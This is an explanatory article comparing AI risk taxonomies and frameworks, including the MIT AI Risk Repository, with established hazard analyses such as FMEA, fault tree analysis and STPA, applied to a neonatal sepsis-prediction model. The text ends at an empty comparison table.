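# New AI risk frameworks and older hazard analyses: why methods multiply and which find more failures

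## What hazard analyses, risk taxonomies and AI safety frameworks are

A hazard analysis is a step-by-step procedure for finding the dangerous states a particular system can get into and what could cause them. Engineers carry out these analyses on aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, usually before the systems enter service. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have built up their own literature, and they use the word "framework" for nearly all of it. It includes categorized lists of the risks AI may pose, methods for assessing those risks, and company policies that make a model's release depend on safeguards.

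*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds fairly little application of established hazard analysis to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. It also finds that some newer practices conflict with established risk management, and warns that uncoordinated initiatives may duplicate work. Whether the new frameworks reveal failures that older methods, adapted for AI, would miss is a separate question, and it is hard to answer partly because of the terminology.

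Hazard analysis developed in weapons programmes, spaceflight and heavy industry. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces it to the military technology of the 1940s and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail and what follows. Fault tree analysis (FTA), which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that produce it, seems to be younger. According to Boeing, which applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived it in 1962. It later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) set out a form of FMEA for the Apollo programme. Also in the 1960s, the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP),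 in which a team goes through a design asking what would happen if there were more of something, less of it, or none. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between the people and machines that control a system, is based on an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. AI risk frameworks have different origins. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reviews forerunners that include policy work from the OECD, guidance on ethical design from the Alan Turing Institute, surveys of language models by machine-learning researchers, and Microsoft's advice to its product teams. Most of this work is recent, and 93% of the 74 documents collected in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) appeared after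 2020.

### Hazard, harm, risk, failure and cause

Rismani and colleagues explain some of the vocabulary with a company repairing the roof of a house, an example that can be extended. The harm to avoid is a worker's injury or death. The hazard is a worker being close to a steep, bare edge. This state can last all day without causing harm, but a gust of wind or a patch of wet moss can turn it into a fall. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a bare edge four floors above concrete poses a greater risk than the same edge on a garden shed.

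A cause is anything that brings the hazard about. If a clamp works loose and the guardrail drops away, the loose clamp is a cause. It is also a failure mode, which is a particular way a part can stop doing its job. The same hazard can also have a cause that involves no failed part. For example, the scaffolders might plan to put up the rail on Tuesday, but the foreman, working from last week's schedule, sends the roofers up on Monday.

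Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, treat "brake failure" as one possible cause of a hazard, the hazard being that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. Analysts who write the broken part into the hazard tend to overlook the other causes. In one of their cases, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on Washington State's ferries move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars and nobody could drive them ashore. Although the devices had worked as intended, the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer following the Reliability Analysis Center's guide to FMEA would instead begin with the failure modes and classify each by its effect on the mission and on safety.

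Definitions of "hazard" differ. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", which includes objects and substances, such as a live cable or a pathogen, as well as states. Leveson and Thomas count only system states or conditions that lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Their definition is better for comparing methods because designers can prevent a state, and two analysts can check whether they have named the same one.

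"Risk" is used even more loosely. ISO/IEC require a probability and a severity. Slattery and colleagues define a risk from AI as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with its development or deployment, and the entries in their database include neither a probability nor a severity. The names of the steps are also used inconsistently. ISO/IEC treat risk analysis as part of risk assessment, while the *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the British product-safety regulator OPSS, treats risk assessment as part of risk analysis.

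### Four things called frameworks

A hazard analysis is a procedure that someone applies to a particular system to produce findings about that system. A risk taxonomy is a list of risks that is complete before anyone considers a particular system. The repository that Slattery and colleagues maintain sorts its 1,725 entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. Abercrombie and colleagues sort harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories, drawing partly on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues.

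A rating scale ranks risks that have already been found. A familiar example is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques AI developers could borrow from other industries, strongly recommends it for comparing risks and setting priorities. But a scale cannot be better than the estimates that go into it. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery maker that calculated that cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

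A policy commits an organisation to do something about a risk at a stated point. Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and says which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches them. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these thresholds with the limits used in older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, a limit that specifies both how bad the event is and how often it may happen. A capability threshold uses what a model can do as a proxy for the risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that this leaves out circumstances such as who might attack and how, and that safeguards are harder to justify when nobody has linked them to a specific way harm could happen.

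For the roof, the four would give quite different things:

| Kind of framework | What it might give the roofing company | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | "The crew may be at the north edge on Monday with no rail, because the foreman and the scaffolders use different schedules" | A particular roof, and a decision about which harms count |
| Risk taxonomy | Falls from height, falling tools, electric shock, heatstroke | Someone to check which entries apply to this job |
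| Rating scale | "Fall from the north edge: unlikely but fatal, so rank it high" | Hazards to rate, and some evidence about likelihood |
| Policy | "Nobody goes up until a rail stands along every open edge" | Knowledge that open edges are where people fall |

Many documents combine these. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a ranking to FMEA, so it contains both a procedure and a scale. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, covers the process from planning to the treatment of risks. Anyone who claims that one framework beats another therefore has to identify which of its parts made it better.

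### Why a list and a procedure do not compete

A risk taxonomy can cover a failure without helping anyone find it, so the repository's taxonomy of 1,725 risks is not necessarily more thorough than a hazard analysis that produced, say, thirty findings. One of the systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed was an algorithm under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies so that doctors can test for it early. Suppose its warnings came too late on some nights because the ward entered its readings in batches. The repository's subdomain on lack of capability or robustness would cover this failure, because it includes any AI system that fails to perform reliably. But it would cover almost any other malfunction of the algorithm just as well, so a hospital that read the whole repository would not learn that entering readings in batches could delay the warnings.

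Procedures can also miss risks, and a list can help analysts find them. Leveson and Thomas require a system's stakeholders to name the losses they care about before the analysis begins. If the hospital names only death and injury, its analysts have little reason to ask whether the babies' medical records could leak. A taxonomy with a section on privacy would remind them to ask. Koessler and Schuett value taxonomies partly because they can inform other techniques in this way, but caution that a list is rarely complete and that companies should not rely on a single one.

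Slattery and colleagues made the same distinction when they built the repository. They left out documents about how to assess risks because they wanted to classify the risks themselves. The repository is therefore a collection of risk lists, and it can't be used to count assessment procedures or judge how good they are.

Comparisons are fairer between two lists or between two procedures. Researchers can compare lists by how many recorded incidents each covers, and procedures by applying them to the same design, with analysts of similar skill and the same number of hours. A list also becomes a kind of procedure when people work through it, and Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. One could usefully compare such a review with FMEA or STPA on the same system.

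### New and adapted methods

Methods range from new to adapted, and a method's name is a poor guide to where it falls. PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) has a new name but is an adaptation of STPA, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. They built it by carrying out STPA on the sepsis algorithm, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They report that STPA's main concepts and steps carried over, with "targeted adaptations" for such things as the opacity of models.

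Methods further along the range add a step to an older procedure. Ziosi and colleagues describe work by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from practice in nuclear power and aviation but uses a taxonomy of features specific to AI systems, including their capabilities and domain knowledge, to guide the search for hazards. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model can do something harmful, are near the far end of the range. Koessler and Schuett class them among the techniques developed specifically for AI.

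Older methods developed in the same way. ICI used a technique called critical examination on management decisions until a production manager named Ken Gee tried it on the design of a new phenol plant. This was the first recognisable HAZOP, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of a safety specialist sometimes credited with inventing the method, and it exposed many hazards and operating problems that ICI would not otherwise have foreseen. The study took three people three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). HAZOP's steps were largely borrowed, but nobody had applied them to a chemical plant before, and that change was enough to produce findings.

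If analysts using PHASE found more failures than analysts using FMEA, the result would support STPA more strongly than it would support new frameworks. Testing whether the AI-specific part of PHASE contributed anything would require comparing PHASE with plain STPA.

### What it would mean for a method to do better

People who say that one method outperforms another may mean that its users find more hazards, that its users find hazards users of other methods miss, or that less harm occurs where people use it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

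Suppose a team using method A reports 40 hazards on a system and a team using method B reports 25. These totals depend a good deal on how finely each team divides its hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping system-level hazards until no more than about seven to ten remain, and a team that ignored this advice could triple its total without finding anything new. Even if every entry is real and both teams divide hazards equally finely, the totals don't show how much the lists overlap. If 15 hazards appear on both lists, A finds 25 that B misses, but a company that replaced B with A would lose the 10 that only B finds. If all 25 of B's hazards are among A's 40, the company can drop B and lose nothing. A company that uses a third method might already have found every hazard that A adds.

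Leveson and Thomas make a claim of the second sort for STPA, a method they developed. They write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that traditional methods found and many more, often ones that involved software and no failure, and that it cost much less. They cite presentations at STPA workshops as support. Their claim is about causal scenarios, the ways a loss could come about, so it does not directly concern the number of hazards. Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed STPA but did not develop it, only "encourage" its use, a milder verdict than they give taxonomies or risk matrices.

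Finding a hazard doesn't reduce harm until somebody changes something. Missing one is still dangerous, and ISO/IEC point out that "safe" properly means protected from recognised hazards only. They also rank a redesign that removes the hazard above guards, and guards above instructions, because guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. Koessler and Schuett tell AI companies to set up structures that ensure the results of risk assessments affect decisions. Method A could do better than method B on both earlier measures and still prevent no harm, if managers ignore its 400-page report but act on B's, which fits on a form they already have to sign. The hazards that only A finds might also be ones that existing safeguards already control.

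Direct evidence about harm is also scarce because catastrophic failures are so rare. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would average more than 300 years between catastrophic failures at the aviation limit of one per billion flight hours. Such crashes are too rare to show which of two hazard analyses is better. Koessler and Schuett note that catastrophic events from AI have never happened, so there is no accident record for comparing methods. The evaluations that Leveson and Thomas cite count scenarios instead of accidents.

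## How many AI risk frameworks exist and how much they overlap

There is no complete count of AI risk frameworks. Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the closest thing to one, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which covers only risk taxonomies. By December 2025 it drew on 74 documents. There are almost certainly more taxonomies, because the team has searched the literature systematically only once and excludes several kinds of document.

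### Four versions of the repository

Slattery and colleagues posted the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository on 14 August 2024. The team announced the second version in *Repository Updates* (2024) and the fourth in *Repository Update* (2025). Exact totals for the third come from *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The journal article that Slattery and colleagues published on 30 March 2026 covers the same 74 documents as the fourth version.

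| Version | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much the literature has grown. Nine documents added about 600 entries in April 2025, but nine more in December raised the total by only 113. (The team reported about 200 additions in December. Its rounded figures for the four versions add up to roughly 1,870, so the totals are safer to use than the increments.) Much of the difference comes from how finely each author divides the subject. The database also counts both categories and subcategories as entries, so a document that lists "Privacy risks", with the leaking of sensitive information as a subcategory, contributes two.

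### How the team built it

On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for records that mentioned AI together with a word such as "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk". After adding papers they found by following citations and asking experts, they had 17,288 records. Software that learns from the reviewers' decisions put the records most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, once the last 50 had contained nothing relevant. This procedure is meant to catch 95% of the relevant records, but it missed one of four papers that the team already knew to be relevant. The software had ranked that paper several thousand places further down. The team attributed this to a bug, switched to another model and found the paper within two records.

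The reviewers read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. The database search found 21 of these, citations led to 13, and experts suggested nine. Since the database search found fewer than half, there are probably more taxonomies that all three methods missed.

A qualifying document must propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to several industries and places. The team excludes documents that are not in English and those about only one sector (such as a taxonomy of failures in medical AI), one kind of risk or one AI tool. The team added the rule about single kinds of risk after registering its plan for the review, and seems to have applied it loosely. A paper on harm to animals and a report on multi-agent AI systems both qualified, although each has entries in only one subdomain.

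Five people then copied out the risks in the original wording, and three sorted the entries by cause and by domain. The causal categories record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain categories record the kind of hazard or harm. For each set of categories, the team started with an existing taxonomy and changed it until the relevant entries fitted. They used Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI for the causes and a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind for the domains.

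Authors attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They place 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages describe how people write about AI risks and are not evidence of what causes harm in practice.

The total of 1,725 is also larger than the number of different risks. Slattery and colleagues could not place 219 entries in any domain, either because the source gave too little detail or because the entry was not a risk by their definition. One document listed only "Governance - Regulation". The remaining 1,506 entries average about 63 per subdomain, and many describe the same thing in different words. A single reviewer coded each entry, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would code them the same way, so differences of a few percentage points between subdomains mean little.

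### Growth in publication and growth in collection

The MIT AI Risk Repository's version history shows when its team added documents, which may be years after they were written. According to the repository, the 13 documents added in December 2024 date from 2018 to 2024, and five of the nine added a year later date from 2023 or 2024.

Sorting all 74 documents by the dates that Slattery and colleagues give produces a different curve. Five date from 2020 or earlier, two from 2021, nine from 2022, 26 from 2023, 21 from 2024 and 11 from 2025. The rise up to 2023 is probably real, since the search of April 2024 covered all those years in the same way. The fall afterwards is harder to interpret because, since that search, documents have entered the MIT AI Risk Repository only if someone recommended them and the team had time to process them. In December 2024 the team promised quarterly updates for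 2025, but only two appeared that year.

The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents recommended to it between May 2024 and March 2025, but only nine of the 78 recommended between March and December 2025. People may have been writing fewer broad taxonomies by then, or they may have already recommended the obvious ones and moved on to narrower documents that the rules exclude. A second systematic search would show which explanation is right.

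### How much the taxonomies overlap

Comparing taxonomies by their headings would be misleading, because authors use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance. The repository avoids some of this confusion by putting leaks and surveillance in different subdomains.

The median document has at least one entry in eight of the 24 subdomains, and individual documents range from one subdomain to 20. The most common subdomain is unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, which appears in 63% of documents. It is followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); compromised privacy (56%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%). The other 19 each appear in fewer than half. The least common are multi-agent risks (7%), which arise when AI systems interact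 with one another, and the welfare and rights of AI systems (3%).

These percentages also give an estimate of how much any two taxonomies overlap. Since 63% of documents cover discrimination, the chance that two picked at random both cover it is about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. Adding up the equivalent figures for all 24 subdomains gives an average of about three and a half in common, which is a modest overlap given that each document covers about eight. The overlap looks much greater when measured by the seven broad domains, because the average document covers two-thirds of them.

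Some of the overlap comes from counting successive editions separately. Weidinger and colleagues have three related taxonomies in the collection. The interim and final versions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also count as two documents. The two versions each cover 11 subdomains and have ten in common.

When the repository launched, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. The broadest of the first 43 documents covers 16 of the original 23 subdomains, which fits that figure. The gap has since narrowed, as a 2024 taxonomy by Gipiškis and colleagues, which the team added in April 2025, covers 20 of the current 24.

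### Do new taxonomies add risks or rearrange them?

At the level of subdomains, new frameworks mostly rearrange known risks. Between August 2024 and December 2025, the repository's team added 31 documents and 948 entries but only one new subdomain, for multi-agent risks. By the team's coding, two of the 74 documents together cover all 24 subdomains. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues covers 13, and a 2025 taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers 18. These two fit the repository well partly because its domains started out as Weidinger's categories and Risto Uuk is one of its authors.

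A more serious reason for caution is that the team's method is designed to fit new entries into existing categories, some of which are very wide. The category "lack of capability or robustness", which would cover the late sepsis warnings, already holds more than a hundred entries. The coding can show that a taxonomy opens up a new area of risk, but a taxonomy whose entries all fit existing categories may still contain new risks.

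Newer frameworks do sometimes add new areas of risk. When the team tried to sort the original entries into Weidinger's six areas, many did not fit, most commonly those about AI system safety, security vulnerabilities, and competition or failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain for system safety, failures and limitations, which now holds 26% of all entries, more than any other. The subdomain on multi-agent risks, added later, also covers risks that a list of single-system failures could easily leave out. In an example from a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. They blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing a path.

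All five documents that cover multi-agent risks entered the repository in or after April 2025, when the category came into use. This could be because the subject is new, or because the coders had no such category when they read the first 56 documents. The welfare of AI systems appears in only two documents, one from 2016 and one from 2025, so a risk can be rare in the literature without being newly identified.

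A new taxonomy may also be useful even if it identifies no new risks. Two of the documents added in December 2025 base their categories on recorded incidents, 499 in one and 135 in the other, which is a firmer basis than speculation. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites the count of 74 frameworks and then presents its own risk vocabulary, so that companies and regulators can exchange risk documentation in a form that computers can process, which MIT's spreadsheets do not allow. The paper also merges its terms into an existing data-protection vocabulary instead of leaving them as a separate scheme.

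### Assessment frameworks and government documents

The repository leaves out frameworks for assessing a particular system. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, mapped 16 of these that governments, companies and non-profit organisations had issued by November 2022. They excluded academic papers because they wanted frameworks in practical use. Nine came from government bodies, and ten had been published or revised in 2022.

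Thirteen of the frameworks set out a procedure, always a questionnaire or checklist. Developers describe their system's purpose, data and likely effects, and an assessor judges the answers. The EU's and Canada's online tools calculate results automatically, but from answers that people type in. Xia and colleagues conclude that the assessments are mainly subjective and open to bias. This is a reasonable inference from the frameworks' design, but the researchers did not have several assessors apply the same framework to the same system, so the size of the problem is unknown.

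They also found that many frameworks list questions without accounting for how one answer affects another. Only the EU's tool changes later questions based on earlier answers. Just two of the 16 cover risks that remain after safeguards are in place or that the safeguards create, and both do so briefly. The government of New South Wales asks, "Are there any residual risks?", which an assessor can answer only after finding the risks in some other way.

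These frameworks have similar principles. Of the 11 that state their principles, all include human and environmental wellbeing, 10 include fairness, reliability and transparency, and only five include people's ability to contest a decision.

The largest collection consists of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort more than 950 of them by the repository's risk categories, among other things. The documents come from AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

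Most of the documents are proposals from American government bodies, largely federal ones, and many don't classify or assess risks, so they don't amount to a thousand AI risk frameworks. The results are more useful for checking which risks receive attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency as the most widely covered subdomains in the documents. Only 34% of the research taxonomies cover security vulnerabilities, and their most common subject is discrimination, which is not among the documents' top five. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are at the bottom of both lists.

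The ranking is provisional. CSET reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before the pilot. A systematic validation was still under way in 2026. The models tend to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. For this reason, an earlier dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned users to disregard the high ranking of governance failure.

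### The older field has hundreds of methods too

Safety engineering had accumulated far more methods long before most of these frameworks existed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, commissioned the *Safety Methods Survey* (2003) to find techniques for its own safety assessments. The survey collected over 500 and chose 19 for closer evaluation. It reasonably argues that a single technique could hardly deal with all the many interacting issues in an air navigation system. *Development of a structured database of safety methods* (Everdij, Blom and Kirwan, 2006) describes work on organising such techniques at what is now the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, whose Safety Methods Database lists hundreds.

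Methods have therefore multiplied outside AI too. The 500 techniques are best compared with the 13 procedures that Xia and colleagues found, since a taxonomy is not a technique. By that comparison AI has few methods, but its literature has grown quickly. Of the 74 taxonomies in the repository, 58 date from 2023 to 2025, whereas the techniques in the 2003 survey had accumulated since at least the 1940s.

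## How three older hazard analyses work when applied to an AI system

Engineers begin FMEA with the parts of a system, FTA with an event they want to prevent, and STPA with the losses that people care about. Applying all three to one AI system helps show what each starting point leads an analyst to notice. The sepsis algorithm that Rismani and colleagues analysed suits this comparison because its developers have published performance figures.

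Late-onset sepsis is an infection that newborns pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often reveal it only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often give antibiotics on suspicion, despite the side effects. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model*, built a model that might let doctors act sooner. They compared the records of 292 very preterm infants who had developed the infection with those of 1,497 who had not, all admitted between 2008 and 2019. The model calculates a risk score every hour from heart rate and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

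The model separates infected from uninfected infants only moderately well. When doctors first suspected an infection, it would give an infected infant a higher score than an uninfected one about 73% of the time. In a simulation of whole hospital stays, it detected at least 47% of infections before doctors suspected them, while staying within three alarms a day, the limit the developers set to avoid alarm fatigue. When Rismani and colleagues wrote, the hospital was running the model only for research, not for diagnosis. The worked examples here are based on hypothetical everyday use, and their ratings and probabilities are illustrative, except for the developers' own figures.

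### FMEA

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA in five steps. Analysts divide the system into parts, write down what each part is for, work out how it could fail (including the causes and effects), score each failure, and choose countermeasures.

For the sepsis system, the parts might be the bedside monitors, the hospital's records system, the model, the alarm rule and the alarm screen. The records system has to pass fresh readings to the model. It could fail by passing them hours late, for instance because the night shift enters readings in batches. The model would then score old data, and the alarm would come late. Analysts follow such effects upwards through the system, so the late alarm is both an effect of the records system's failure and a failure mode of the whole warning system.

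The model itself is harder to fit into the table. Software seldom breaks the way a valve does, so analysts list incorrect behaviour instead, such as a low score for an infected infant. But by the developers' figures, the model may miss up to 53% of infections at the stage when a warning would help most, even when it runs as designed. An analyst would be sensible to list these misses anyway because they could do so much harm, but the entry would describe the model's normal performance, with no broken part to repair.

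To score a failure, analysts calculate its risk priority number:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Sulaman and colleagues rate each factor from 1 to 5, so the product lies between 1 and 125. Severity runs from no impact to catastrophe, and occurrence from a probability of 0.01% to 50%. Their detectability scale, as printed, gives a 5 to causes that existing controls are most likely to catch, so better detection would raise the risk score. The table follows the usual convention instead, in which a 5 means that existing controls will probably miss the cause.

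| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records system | Readings reach the model hours late, because staff enter them in batches | Late alarm, late treatment | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Alarm rule | Alarm goes off for an uninfected infant, because the threshold is low | Needless blood test, perhaps needless antibiotics | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |

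A team working down this list would deal with the false alarms first. That might be the right order, but the multiplication is a poor reason to choose it, because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they only rank things. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad. If the team had labelled the worst severity 10 instead of 5, the severities would stay in the same order, but the late readings would score 60 and move to the top of the list.

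The occurrence scale causes a second problem. A probability of 50% is 5,000 times as high as one of 0.01%, but its occurrence score is only five times as high. Take two equally severe failures. One happens 50% of the time, and existing controls catch 90% of cases, so 5% of infants suffer the effect. The other happens 0.01% of the time, and controls catch only 10% of cases, so about 0.009% of infants suffer it. The common failure gets a 5 for occurrence and a 1 for detectability, while the rare one gets a 1 and a 5. They have the same risk priority number, although the common failure harms infants more than 500 times as often.

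Neither problem affects the list of failures, which is the main product of FMEA. Teams can also rank failures without multiplying anything. FMECA, as Sulaman and colleagues describe it, ranks them by severity.

### FTA

In fault tree analysis (FTA), analysts choose one unwanted event, called the top event, and work down to its causes. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for nuclear plant control systems, explains how they connect the events with logic gates. An event above an OR gate occurs if any one of its causes does, while an event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The analysts stop at basic events, which they do not break down further.

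For the sepsis system, a small tree might look like this:

- **Infection treated too late** (OR)
  - P: the pharmacy delivers the antibiotics late
  - Nobody orders tests in time (AND)
    - S: doctors do not recognise the signs in time
    - The warning system gives no effective warning (OR)
      - D: readings reach the model hours late
      - M: the model scores the infant below the threshold
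      - F: staff have stopped acting on alarms

The AND gate is there because the ward has two chances to catch an infection, the alarm and the doctors' own observation. Writing + for OR and × for AND, the analysts can turn the tree into an equation and multiply it out:

Late treatment = P + S × (D + M + F) = P + S×D + S×M + S×F

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any event were removed. The pharmacy's delay is enough on its own. The other three sets pair the doctors' oversight with one way for the warning to fail. A late delivery combined with late readings would also lead to late treatment, but that combination is not minimal, because the late delivery is enough on its own. Teikari's example is a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump can fail in four ways,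 so there are 16 minimal cut sets, all pairs. If a single event were among them, the second pump would not be giving the protection it should.

If analysts have data on the basic events, they can also estimate how often the top event will occur. Suppose that, for infected infants, the probabilities are 2% for P, 30% for S, 5% for D, 50% for M (roughly what the developers' simulation suggests) and 10% for F. Multiplying within each cut set gives 2%, 1.5%, 15% and 3%. These add up to 21.5%, but that total counts some infants more than once. Subtracting the overlaps gives 18.8%. Without the warning system the figure would be 31.4%, so the system appears well worthwhile.

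This calculation assumes that the basic events are independent, which is doubtful here. Both the model and the doctors may well miss an infant whose heart rate and oxygen barely change. If doctors overlooked the signs in 50% rather than 30% of the infants the model misses, the largest cut set would contribute 25% instead of 15%.

The tree also covers only late treatment. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) notes that analysts need a known hazard, failure or accident before they can begin FTA. The hospital would have to draw another tree to study needless antibiotics.

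### STPA

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis system using Leveson and Thomas's four steps. The first step is to name the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. The team listed loss of the infant's life or health, the doctor's reputation, patient privacy and time, and a supplement to the paper adds loss of quality. They then divided the work into data collection, model development and clinical use, and listed hazards for each. The hazards in clinical use are that the doctor misunderstands the model's output, gives antibiotics after a wrong diagnosis of sepsis, or diagnoses sepsis too late. By Leveson and Thomas's definitions, the misunderstanding is probably a cause rather than a hazard, because it concerns one person's beliefs and not the state of the whole system.

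In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The doctor orders blood cultures from the laboratory and prescribes drugs for the infant. The alarm counts as feedback if hospital policy lets doctors ignore it, but as a command if they have to act on it, in which case the warning system sits above the doctor in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions, partly because they want the diagram to show who is accountable for what. The choice may matter less for finding hazards. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistaking a command for feedback seldom changes the results much, because analysts look for missing feedback later.

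The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four forms, which the command to prescribe antibiotics can illustrate:

| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Absent | The doctor does not prescribe antibiotics when the infant has sepsis |
| Present but unsafe | The doctor prescribes antibiotics when the infant's signs have another cause |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The doctor prescribes antibiotics hours after the signs of sepsis appear |
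| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doctor ends the course while the infant is still infected |

A complete entry has five parts: who gives the command, the type of error, the command itself, the context that makes it unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. The context must be the infant's actual condition, not what the doctor believes it to be, because the final step covers the reasons for mistaken beliefs.

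Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete". Even if this is right, the forms cover only the ways a command can go wrong. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, and can leave a command out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram of clinical use to keep it simple, so they did not examine what happens if, say, a nurse notices a change at night and does not call the doctor.

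They found nine unsafe control actions in data collection, twelve in model development and twelve in clinical use. Some of these involve mistakes made long before any infant is at risk. For example, the data team might train the model on measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model would then look accurate in tests, but on the ward it would mostly tell doctors what they already suspected. Van den Berg and colleagues had taken care to avoid this, so here STPA identified a hazard the developers already knew about.

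The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why somebody might fail to carry out a correct command, as when the laboratory loses a blood sample. The controller, which is the person or machine giving commands, may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe command from elsewhere, or have a wrong process model. A process model is STPA's term for a controller's picture of the thing it controls.

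### Harm without a failure

A wrong process model can cause harm even when every part of the sepsis system works as specified. Suppose an infant has faint signs of infection and scores below the alert threshold, as may happen with about half of infections at this stage. The doctor knows that the system checks every infant each hour, so she takes the lack of an alert as a sign that this one is well. She waits, and treatment starts too late. Rismani and colleagues describe the main element of this scenario, a doctor who assumes that the risk is low because no alert has come.

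The lack of an alarm should reassure the doctor only slightly. Suppose she would put the chance of sepsis at 10% based on the signs alone. Of 1,000 such infants, 100 would have sepsis, and the model would miss 53 of them. Even if it never gave a false alarm, it would also give no alarm for the 900 without sepsis, so 53 of the 953 infants with no alarm, or 5.6%, would have sepsis. With false alarms, the figure would be a little higher. The lack of an alarm therefore roughly halves the risk but is far from ruling sepsis out.

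The fault tree includes the model's missed alert and the doctor's oversight, as events M and S, but treats them as unrelated. In the scenario, the doctor is more likely to overlook an infection because the model gives no alert. With the tree's illustrative numbers, if reliance on the system raised the share of infections that doctors overlook from 30% to more than about 52%, more infants would get late treatment than if the hospital had never installed the system. Telling doctors that the system misses about half of early infections might help, but replacing a sensor would not.

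### What each method found and missed

| Finding | FMEA | FTA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
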